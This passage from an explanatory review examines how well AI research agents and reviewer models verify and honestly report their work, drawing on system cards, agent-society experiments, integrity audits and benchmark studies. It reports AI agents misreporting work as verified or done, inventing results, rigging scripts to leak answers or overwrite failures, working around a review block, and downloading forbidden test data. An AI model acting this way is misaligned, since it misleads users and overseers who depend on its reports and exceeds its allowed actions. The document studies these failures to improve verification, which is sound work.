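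The personas agent started with the claim that traits trained into a model would carry over to behaviour it had not been trained on, but dropped it when an early test found no effect. After its reviewer gave a later draft 3 out of 10, the agent ran stronger experiments. It compared its method with a rival method given the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. During the extension, it used nine hours of computing to try a new method, which failed, and it recorded the failure.

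The tabular agent had settled on a negative finding when a repeat of the experiment on a second model seemed to reverse it. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. This might show a healthy suspicion of positive results, but it might equally show attachment to an earlier conclusion, since the new result contradicted the paper the agent was already writing.

The agents that ran the projects also caught mistakes by their subagents. The researchers found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented a result. The agent in charge noticed each one, and none reached the final papers. The researchers had specifically told these agents to double-check their subagents' work.

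Five out of five is encouraging but imprecise. If the agent caught only 55 percent of such misreports on average, it would still catch five in a row about one time in 20, because

0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05

The five misreports are also only the ones the researchers found in the logs. Any that both the agent and the researchers missed would not be counted.

Giving up a claim is also the right decision only if the test could have supported it. Suppose an agent tries six ideas, two of which really work, and each of its small experiments has a 30 percent chance of revealing that an idea works. The chance of missing both good ideas is then

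0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

About half the time, this agent would honestly report a negative result on a problem that two of its own ideas had solved. Nguyen raised the same objection to the tabular paper, saying that the agent had reported what it found but that its evidence was too weak for its conclusion.

### A verification that never happened

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports how they behave in its own staff's daily work. It does this in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model in both Princeton trials, describes five problems from a sample of about 5,600 sessions. People flagged them by hand and gave each one or more of four labels:

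- Fabrication means that the model invented important details it had never observed.
- Cheap verification skipped means that it stated a guess as fact when checking would have been easy.
- Ignored correction means that it repeated a behaviour despite a correction already in place, such as a note in its memory files or repeated feedback from the user.
- Instruction following failure means that it ignored or forgot an important instruction.

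The clearest failure of self-checking began when a researcher asked Claude to load a dataset and build a viewer for its conversations. A text file that came with the data listed Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model that had written the conversations. The researcher doubted this and asked where Claude had seen it. Claude admitted that its only source was one line in that file. The researcher then suggested sending a subagent to examine the record of a particular run.

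The subagent reported that it couldn't link the dataset to that run and guessed that the model was Opus 4.7. Claude wrote in its reasoning that it would check the two most important facts itself, but it checked only side issues, not whether the subagent had found the right run. It then told the researcher that the model was Opus 4.7 and added, "I verified this myself". A colleague who had created the dataset later confirmed that the model was Haiku 4.5.

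Anthropic labels this a fabrication. Claude's first answer was correct, but Claude replaced it with a wrong one while trying to verify it, as GPT-3.5 often did when revising its answers in experiments by Huang and colleagues. Claude also removed the subagent's warning.

In another session, a user asked Claude to watch several proposed code changes until they were ready to merge. Claude kept reporting that it was watching them when its monitoring program had stopped, or was reading the wrong source and missing failures. After the user corrected it a second time, Claude wrote a rule about this in its memory files, then broke the rule several times. When the user finally asked directly whether it was watching, Claude said it wasn't.

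In a third case, Claude left a new feature off some of an app's screens, saying they had no language setting. When the user asked why the feature was missing from those screens, Claude checked the code and found that it had been wrong. This is an example of what Anthropic describes as skipping an easy check.

Anthropic collected these examples to show where the model falls short of a competent researcher or engineer, so they don't show how often it fails. According to the same card, Opus 4.8 is much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported. Anthropic says its tests of this diligence are short and simple, which makes them less predictive of behavior in long sessions, where such failures are most likely.

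### Counts for the later models

For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic examined 886 uses of a nearly final version. Claude itself read the transcripts, flagged problems that a competent employee would avoid or that seemed clearly fixable, and the company grouped them by type. It then published an example of each of these five:

| Problem | Number flagged, of 886 | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 | Reported that a software release was healthy after checking for one kind of error |
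| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | Called a workflow "verified end-to-end" without running it |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 | Tried to mark its own code as a person's to avoid a second review |
| Ignored an instruction or required step | 4 | Built a screenshot tool that could have disrupted the user's video meeting |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 | Reported a security flaw from a test it had not run |

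In the first example, 77,000 errors had accumulated under a name that Claude hadn't searched for. The last example is closest to an experimental result. Claude opened a session to test whether two stored passwords with the same name could be confused, then did nothing in it. Its report still called the choice between them "indeterminate". When the user asked for proof, Claude found the session was empty and wrote that "indeterminate" implied an observation, "when the truth is *we never looked*".

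These examples were again chosen to show shortcomings, partly for their severity. The counts are more informative (41 of 886 is 4.6 percent), but Anthropic doesn't report how many problems Claude missed or flagged wrongly. False claims are also easiest to spot in a transcript if something later exposes them. The user who ran the "verified" workflow got an error immediately, but if nobody had run it, the transcript might have looked fine.

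The card also describes four sessions meant to be typical, which Anthropic picked from those with middling scores for value. All four largely succeeded. In one, Claude noticed that the description of some existing code was inaccurate. In another, it presented its work as verified by that evening's run, although the code had changed since, and the user had to push it to run the final version. In a third, it made a confident but wrong claim about how customers run the software.

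Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the model's weaknesses as more modest than those of some predecessors, with fewer reckless actions. The main problems are still familiar ones, as the model often states easy-to-check guesses as facts, exaggerates how complete its work is and fails to verify important claims. The card gives no examples or sample size for these findings. In a separate automated test, the model was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

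The card also quotes METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found Mythos 5.1 especially strong on tasks where a clear score gives plenty of feedback, but below expert level on an open-ended research task and at judging arguments.

### A journal run by agents

Anthropic's cards describe agents working beside a person who can object, but in a much larger experiment, agents mostly worked with only each other. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues in which 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. About two thirds ran on Claude models. The agents shared a preprint server and chat rooms, and they kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. The people chose topics and provided hardware but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

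The first laboratory had 62 agents. Before their papers came out, 20 of them made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims, often within hours, though nobody required them to. These counts don't show what share of their errors the agents caught, because they leave out uncorrected errors. The result may also not apply to the other laboratories, because the first had a structured replication procedure and its papers accounted for all of the agents' advantage when two Gemini models compared agent papers with human ones.

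The agents also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and other agents then cited both equally often. Only 22.6 percent of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Most of its referees read only the text. When a credit outage stopped the referees, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically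 significant.

Reading the text alone worked much less well. The referees objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 revised versions. Treating the revised versions as acceptable gives

J = 11/16 − 10/16 ≈ 0.06

which is close to no information at all. The revised papers openly disclosed the limitation, however, so the low value mainly shows that the referees couldn't distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one. A referee who wanted the weakness removed would have had reason to object both times.

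A guest editor tested 276 of the referees' criticisms by turning them into programs and running them on the stored data. About half of the criticisms that the referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion (77 of 156), compared with a fifth of the minor ones (24 of 120). The referees therefore judged importance better than chance. The editor tested only problems that a referee had already raised, so these figures don't measure what share of errors checking by code would find.

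Agents recomputed the main findings from the saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. But this check would not expose the script that overwrote failures with correct answers, because that script's output file would match the paper.

The agents were weakest at interpreting what they had measured. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68 percent treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. Nguyen found the same mistake in the tabular paper. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

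### Papers that don't match their experiments

*Into the Unknown*, a preprint dated 13 October 2026, reports worse results. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers written by nine agents. Scientists set the questions and the standards before they saw any submissions. They found integrity defects in 114 papers, or 84 percent, and none of the 135 met every standard.

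EconoTimes describes the types of defects without formally defining the term. Some papers described experiments that never took place. Others contained figures that differed from the experiment's logs, or conflicted with the code that was supposed to support their findings. In all of these cases, the paper does not match the record of the work, so a poor choice of experiment would not count as a defect unless the paper also misdescribed it.

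GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity review 11 times in 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol six times and Claude Opus 5.5 four times. The other six agents never passed. The agents also assessed their own work, and the reviewers considered 58 of the 64 assessments too lenient.

### Why the findings diverge

The Princeton group found no significant misrepresentation in its agents' papers, while the Carnegie Mellon reviewers found defects in 84 percent of theirs. Part of the gap may come from what each study counted. Suppose a paper makes 100 claims that a reviewer can check against the logs, each claim has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and one mismatch is enough to fail the paper. The share of papers that fail is then

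1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An agent that is right 98 percent of the time would score very badly by this standard. Reporting an experiment that never took place is more serious than a small mistake, but the published counts don't separate the two. The Princeton researchers looked more narrowly for evidence that an agent had hidden or distorted results to strengthen its case.

Instructions to verify are another plausible reason. The Princeton agents had a standing instruction to double-check their subagents, and they caught all five known misreports. In Anthropic's example, an agent passed on a subagent's guess as verified fact. Both used Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain the contrast, but selection can, because Anthropic was looking for failures in thousands of sessions. The researcher in Anthropic's example had also asked for verification, so asking for it doesn't guarantee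 it. None of these studies compared agents with and without the instruction. Kraishan made that comparison with Claude models on office tasks and found that telling them to check every result didn't help them notice wrong values.

How often an agent passes also depends on its model. In *Into the Unknown*, reviewers applied the same standards to all nine agents, and the number of passes ranged from 0 to 11 out of 15. GPT-5.6 Sol passed more often than the more recent Claude Opus 5.5, so newer models are not always better. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would occur in about 14 percent of such comparisons if the two were equally reliable. The gap between Astra and the six agents that never passed is far too large for chance to explain, though differences in their harnesses may have contributed.

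The tasks also made honest reporting easier in some studies than in others. Most experiments in the 936-agent society trained or probed fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. The ledger linked every reported number to a file. Having to fill in such a ledger makes it harder for an agent to report an experiment it never ran.

Finally, the judges differed in what they knew. The society's agents checked one another's work, and Claude flagged the problems with Mythos 5. The strictest verdicts came from people who had set the questions or spent months on them. In both studies where people could compare their verdicts with the agents' self-assessments, the agents had rated their own work too highly, by a grade or two in the Princeton trials and in nine cases out of ten at Carnegie Mellon. Some of the people's strictness could be bias against papers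 they knew came from an AI. The Princeton group has released its graders' reviews and invited other experts to judge the agents' work.

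## Does a reviewer agent help if it runs on the same model?

Each agent in the Princeton trials sent its drafts to a subagent that acted as referee, and both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. This design is common because a harness that already calls one base model can easily start more instances of it, with different instructions for writing the code, criticising the analysis and reviewing the paper.

The AI Scientist (2024) included an automated reviewer that ran on GPT-4o. It read the text of a finished paper and returned scores and a decision, as a conference referee would. For papers that GPT-4o had also written, the same model did both the writing and the reviewing. Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its balanced accuracy, which gives accepted and rejected papers equal weight, was 65 percent, compared with 66 percent for human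 reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. Both figures correspond to a J of about 0.3.

That was a respectable result, but people had written the test papers, so it doesn't show how well GPT-4o judges papers by GPT-4o. The reviewer also never saw the code. In the paper about the two-branch network, the text described the enlarged input, but the program discarded it, which was visible only in the code.

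Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) describe a recent version of the design in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They gave groups of coding agents a field to work in but no scientific ideas, and a fresh agent reviewed every result. The researchers have found no major scientific error in the part of the work they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take months. Until they complete one, the agents' reviews are the main check on the rest.

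### What a second instance changes

A new instance of the model starts without the conversation that produced the work, which should remove most self-attribution bias. The harness can also prompt it to look for faults, and can give it different information. In the mirroring experiment, a reviewer could spot the misreported average with the file of error rates but not from the paper alone.

A reviewer agent that runs on the same model has the same training and knowledge, so it can repeat a mistake that comes from missing knowledge. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes agents for economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would pass undetected if the agent proposing it and the agent checking it shared the mistake. A review that finds no errors does not show that the claim is correct.

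Giving a model the role of reviewer can also make it seem better at finding errors when it has only become more critical. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and faulty programs for more than 700 tasks. They asked for a yes-or-no verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a repair. The models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when they had to provide explanations and repairs.

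### Thirty artefacts with five planted errors each

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by a fresh session of the same model with review by a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Reviewers looked for the 150 errors under ten conditions, with 90 sessions per condition. Some reviews used Claude, and others used GPT-5.4 or one of two Gemini models.

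Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines recall (the detection rate) with precision, the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer that reports 20 problems in an artefact, including four of the five planted errors, has a recall of 80 percent but a precision of 20 percent, so its F1 is 32 percent. The table shows seven of the ten conditions, in percent. Song averaged F1 over sessions, so the F1 scores differ slightly from those calculated from the average precision and recall shown.

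| Reviewer | What it saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | The whole conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Claude, same session, second review | The conversation and its first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |
| Claude, fresh session | The request and the artefact | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Claude, fresh session | The artefact | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The artefact | 34.2 | 23.9 | 27.0 |
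| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The artefact | 29.2 | 29.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | The artefact | 27.5 | 39.8 | 32.1 |

Reviewing in a fresh session worked only slightly better than reviewing in the same session, and the difference may be due to chance. The fresh session had slightly lower recall and did better only because it reported fewer problems that matched no planted error. Reviewing a second time in the same session was clearly worse than reviewing in a fresh one.

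*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), an earlier paper from the same project, first reported a clear advantage for fresh sessions. That advantage came from the first of three runs, in which fresh-session review scored 37.2 percent and same-session review 25.7. In the second run, same-session review scored higher, at 28.6 percent against 25.0. Song later had to discard the third same-session run because 92 percent of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so there was no way to confirm that they were unedited output from a reviewer. With that run included, the fresh-session advantage would still have been statistically significant.

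Combining reviews made a bigger difference. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7 percent), while one fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85 (56.7 percent). But the GPT-5.4 review alone found 64, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. On the 29 artefacts where Song could compare them, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, not a significant difference. So the gain may come mostly from adding a stronger reviewer, whether or not it is a different model from the author.

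Some evidence suggests that using a different model also helps in itself. Two Claude sessions shared 52 percent of the errors that either one found, while a Claude session shared 46 percent with GPT-5.4 and 37 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the tutorials, every outside reviewer scored higher than every Claude condition, even though one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude overall. On code, however, Claude's fresh session scored 40.7 percent and GPT-5.4 scored at most 37.2 percent.

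These results need independent confirmation. Song worked alone, and the records of the Claude reviews contain no raw model output. The scoring program accepted a finding with the right line number even if it described a different fault. It also compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, although 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's correct findings. The 56.7 percent is also the best result among the mixed pairs, and the lowest was 44.7 percent.

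### Ten models review one another's code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested reviewers on real errors made by agents. Ten coding agents worked through 280 chains of 20 software requests, building on their own earlier code without being told whether it was right. On average, they completed 51 percent of the chains. The average rose to 59 percent when the agents received a message after each failed request, telling them only that verification had failed, and got one attempt at a repair. A reviewer agent could send the same message if it could tell failed work from successful work.

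To test whether a reviewer helps when it runs on the same model, the researchers took 109 faulty implementations from each of ten models and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request, written by the same model in another attempt. Hidden tests from the original software projects determined which implementations were correct. Each model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations in fresh sessions, without knowing which model had written them. It could write and run its own tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

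No reviewer had a J (the rejection rate for faulty implementations minus the rate for correct ones) above 0.15. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, rejecting 23 percent of the faulty implementations and 8 percent of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra rejected far more of both, about 60 percent of the faulty implementations and 58 percent of the correct ones, so it was no better at telling them apart. GLM-5.3-Flash had a J slightly below zero.

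The self-review results are the most relevant to a same-model referee. The three GPT models accepted 68 to 82 percent of their own faulty code, compared with 37 to 52 percent of other models' faulty code. They rejected 14 to 34 percent of their own correct code, compared with 45 to 61 percent of other models' correct code. Both differences are about 30 points, so these models were more lenient towards their own code but not much better or worse at telling correct code from faulty code. Claude Opus 5.5 also accepted more of its own faulty code than of other models' (91 percent against 75), while most of the other lenient reviewers showed little or no difference.

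This leniency can't come from earlier conversation, because the reviewers had none. A likely reason is that a model reviewing its own code reads the request the same way it did when writing the code. In Khullar's experiments, by contrast, a fresh conversation let the rater separate working from failing patches almost perfectly. The faulty code in BOBA was probably harder to judge because an agent had already tested it and declared it finished, so many of the easier errors would have been gone.

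Every author model had also solved the same request in another attempt, so the models didn't simply lack the ability. But some of the faulty code may have followed a reasonable reading of an unclear request. Language models wrote the specifications from the hidden tests and other models checked them, but no person has reviewed them yet.

### How another benchmark reached 99 percent

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports a far better result for research papers. Its benchmark, CRED, measures whether a language model finds errors in studies of public policies such as taxes and subsidies. The first reasoning models found about 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent in papers with a single planted error. But in BOBA, GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently the same base model, accepted 55 percent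 of faulty implementations.

One reason for the gap is that CRED and BOBA contain different kinds of error. CRED covers error types from a codebook the researchers had drawn up, and a planted error probably conflicts with something else in the paper. Many of the faults in BOBA were harder to see from the code. The most common was that an agent had broken a feature the request didn't mention, and agents also left out parts of the request. To notice either, a reviewer has to work out what the program should do and test it.

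False alarms may matter even more. The 99 percent figure measures recall, which a verifier can raise by listing many possible errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an older model, Codex 5.5, which led the benchmark when they chose it. The BOBA reviewers had to accept or reject each program, and every faulty program had a correct counterpart, so a reviewer gained nothing by rejecting every program.

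*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) shows how much these two numbers can differ. Its developers planted errors in scientific code, such as a flipped sign or a confusion of degrees and radians, and also submitted 69 changes without planted errors. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 46 of the 47 faulty changes that reached the reviewer, but it also rejected 40 of the 69 clean ones. The table applies these rates and some from BOBA to the earlier example, in which 30 of 100 results are wrong.

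| Reviewer | Faulty work rejected | Correct work rejected | J | Wrong among accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, BOBA | 23% | 8% | 0.15 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, BOBA | 45% | 42% | 0.04 | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra, BOBA | 60% | 58% | 0.01 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, astrophysics | 98% | 58% | 0.40 | 2% |

The astrophysics reviewer would be very useful to someone who can accept losing or rechecking more than half of the correct results. Its supposedly clean changes may also have contained real faults. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that its auditor found genuine defects in material the researchers had built themselves. The paper also warns that a recall figure can't be applied to another setting unless it comes with its false alarm rate, decision rule and task description.

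The harm from false alarms depends on what the agent does next. Cuadron and Gupta randomly rejected some correct submissions from two coding agents, in addition to rejecting faulty ones. Rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points, because the agents almost never broke working code. Rejecting half of the correct submissions erased most of the gain from the true rejections. In research, a false alarm could also lead an agent to drop a true claim.

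### Nine judges and two votes

Using several reviewers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On a second set with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

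Some agreement on wrong answers is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But models from the same company agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, grading the other models against the judge's own answers. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake.

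Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much such overlap reduces the value of a panel. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and suppose these scores have the same variance v for every judge and an average correlation of ρ between judges. The variance of the average of n scores is then

v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent judges it would be v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

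m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli had nine models from seven families choose the better of two replies in 1,000 cases. The average correlation was 0.44, so the panel counted as

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) ≈ 2

votes. Adding judges hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 here. The best single judge was right 95.5 percent of the time and the panel 92.7 percent, though a user would need the correct answers to know which judge was best.

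In another test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9 percent of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and some items were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

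The benefit of mixing model families in a panel is less clear. In Kohli's sentence test, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found a larger difference, with average correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judges, which included the same models with different prompts, were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each individual judge.

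These studies measure votes, but in a review it can be enough for one reviewer to notice the error. If each of two reviewers misses a share q of the errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss

q² + ρq(1 − q)

Suppose two reviewers each flag 40 percent of wrong results and 10 percent of right ones, as in the earlier example, and the harness rejects any result that either reviewer flags. The table uses the SynthAVE correlations for both wrong and right results. Those correlations come from a very different task, so the table's figures are only illustrative.

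| Second reviewer | Correlation | Wrong results flagged | Right results flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or one that flags exactly the same results | 1 | 40% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Same family | 0.53 | 51% | 14% | 0.37 |
| Different family | 0.34 | 56% | 16% | 0.40 |
| Fully independent | 0 | 64% | 19% | 0.45 |

A second reviewer from the same model family helps in this example because it catches some errors that the first missed. A reviewer from another family catches a few more, but also rejects more correct work. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found a similar trade-off on ordinary code. Repeated reviews improved its auditor's recall, with roughly the same increase in false alarms for each gain. Pooling model families increased coverage, but added more false alarms for each gain.

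An average correlation also hides differences between errors. A second review by the same model can catch an error that the model detects only some of the time, but more reviews won't help if the model never detects it.

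## Do checks tied to logs, code and reruns work better?

Language models on a panel can agree on a wrong verdict because they share training and knowledge. Checking a paper against its log files avoids this problem. If the paper gives an error rate of 7.7 percent and the log gives 9.1 percent, a few lines of code will find the mismatch, however convincing the paper sounds.

But matching a claim to a record is a narrower task than judging it. A match shows only that the claim agrees with what the program recorded, while a model that judges the claim can in principle notice any fault, including an unfair comparison. Models aren't always good at judging claims, however. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, a 2023 chemistry agent, whose developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed outcomes when it evaluated its own work.

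### One number on its way into a paper

In the mirroring experiment, the program logged error rates of 7.6, 8.0 and 7.5 percent for the three runs with mirrored pictures, and the agent's paper gives their average, 7.7 percent.

The simplest automatic check searches the log for the number in the paper. Here it would reject the correct figure, because 7.7 is an average and no single run produced it. It would accept 7.5, the best run, if the agent reported it as the average. A better check records which runs the claim is based on and recomputes the average from them. Rerunning the program also tests whether it produces the values in the log.

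| Fault | Search the log for the number | Recompute from the right runs | Rerun the program | Read the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the number | Caught, unless it matches by chance | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| It reported the best run as the average | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Copies of test pictures were in the training set | Missed | Missed | Missed | Can be caught |
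| One classifier had twice as much training | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught only if the reader sees why it matters |

A plain search of the agent's files would have missed most of the unsupported values that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found, because those values appeared somewhere in the files. Reading code can reveal more, as when the editor in the 936-agent society found a script that replaced failed attempts with correct answers.

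### Four faults in two research systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of the AI Scientist, for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting whichever measure looks best, and selecting experiments by their test scores. To rule out answers remembered from training, they invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

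For the benchmark test, each system had to choose 4 of 20 datasets with meaningless names. The prompt listed the best known score on each, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of how the list was ordered, in 82 percent of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist made 47 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18 percent when the researchers withheld the scores.

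To detect leakage, the researchers flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels at random, which limited legitimate accuracy to about 80 or 70 percent. Neither system trained on the test data. But the AI Scientist reported 100 percent accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97.5 percent in another. In those runs, it had used part of the dataset or generated a new one, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. It reported these scores even though the prompt had given the ceiling as the best known score.

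The third test offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the researchers added noise to one to lower its scores. Neither system favoured the measure with the higher scores. The order of the list again influenced Agent Laboratory's choice, and the AI Scientist used other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs.

Both systems failed the selection test. A researcher should choose a method by its validation score and use the test data only once, after choosing. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five finished experiments whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the percentage of 200 trials.

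| Experiment selected | Agent Laboratory | AI Scientist v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best on validation, original test scores | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| Best on validation, test scores reversed | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| Worst on validation, original test scores | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Worst on validation, test scores reversed | 10.0 | 49.0 |

This doesn't require intent to deceive. The harness shows the test scores to the model that makes the selection, and a developer could fix the fault by hiding them. But a reader of the finished paper sees one good result and no sign of the experiments that scored lower.

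### What logs and code add to the paper

Luo and colleagues then measured how well a language model could detect the four faults. For each fault, they prepared 200 projects, half of which contained it. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash rules for spotting the fault, plus either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. The table gives detection rates and false alarm rates in percent, along with J.

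| Fault | Paper alone: detected | False alarms | J | With logs and code: detected | False alarms | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 67 | 52 | 0.15 | 87 | 42 | 0.45 |
| Data leakage | 47 | 56 | −0.09 | 83 | 22 | 0.61 |
| Misused measures | 42 | 44 | −0.02 | 76 | 29 | 0.47 |
| Selection by test score | 32 | 25 | 0.07 | 67 | 27 | 0.40 |
| All four | 47 | 44 | 0.03 | 78 | 30 | 0.48 |

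With only the paper, the model was close to guessing. If 30 of 100 papers had one of these faults and an editor rejected every paper the model flagged, 29 percent of the accepted papers would still be faulty. With logs and code, that share would fall to 12 percent.

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers built the test. They inserted examples of data leakage and misused measures by hand because these faults were rare or absent in the systems' real output. For leakage, they describe changing the code and the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, nothing in it could have revealed the leak. They also told the model which fault to look for, which an ordinary reviewer wouldn't know. Even with the better evidence in the logs, the model raised a false alarm on 30 percent of the sound projects, because access to logs doesn't improve a model's judgment.

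Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Many systems could supply the code but not the logs. Ding and colleagues found that 83 percent of the systems they surveyed release their code, but fewer than half as many release seeds or traces. They call this shortage of checkable evidence the "verification gap".

The gap also affects the nine systems in the survey that use their results to choose the next experiment. In seven, the check was a mechanical rerun, and in one, the developers claimed validation without an outside check. Only one had external validation inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents. These classifications are less certain than the release figures because a second coder agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what it had released.

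### Finding 25 false claims among 50

Having the logs isn't always enough, since they can run to millions of lines. *DiscoveryAgent* describes a research system that saves its code, data and reports after every step, so that a separate audit agent can trace a claim back to the work behind it. Its developers compared these records with those of the AI scientist Kosmos and a coding agent that keeps working towards a fixed goal. All three systems had built classifiers for variable stars.

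The developers took 50 claims from each system and altered 25 of them to make the results look better, then repeated this with five different selections of claims. GPT-5.6 Sol had to identify the altered claims by searching the records. On DiscoveryAgent's records it reached an F1 of 0.965, about the score for missing one of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagging one genuine claim. It scored lower on the other two systems' records.

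With only the report and no records, F1 fell to 0.27 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.14 for Kosmos and 0.32 for the coding agent. All three scores are below the 0.67 that an auditor would have scored by flagging all 50 claims.

When auditors missed an error, the evidence was often in the record but hard to find. One altered claim gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7 percent instead of 44.3 percent. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary in Kosmos's records pointed to another file for the true value. In the coding agent's report, the developers deleted a warning that the same data had been used to choose and evaluate the model. All three auditors missed the deletion, because the evidence was scattered across experiments.

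These results come from the developers' own test on one research task. The original claims came from the systems' reports, and each altered claim contradicted a record that still held the original evidence. The test therefore measures how well an auditor finds mismatches between claims and records. An unaltered claim based on a faulty experiment would have counted as genuine.

A small trial with people had a similar result. Eight reviewers had an hour to find errors that the developers had planted in a paper. The four with an AI audit agent and the full records found 3.5 of the planted errors on average, and the four with only the paper and the code found 0.25. The trial can't show how much of the difference came from the records and how much came from having an agent to search them.

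An audit agent also found a fault that nobody had planted. While building a model to predict the effects of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data against its instructions. The audit agent traced the download to a particular round. The developers went back to the saved state from the end of round five, blocked such downloads and continued. Without the saved states, they might have had to start again.

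### Blocking a claim until the evidence exists

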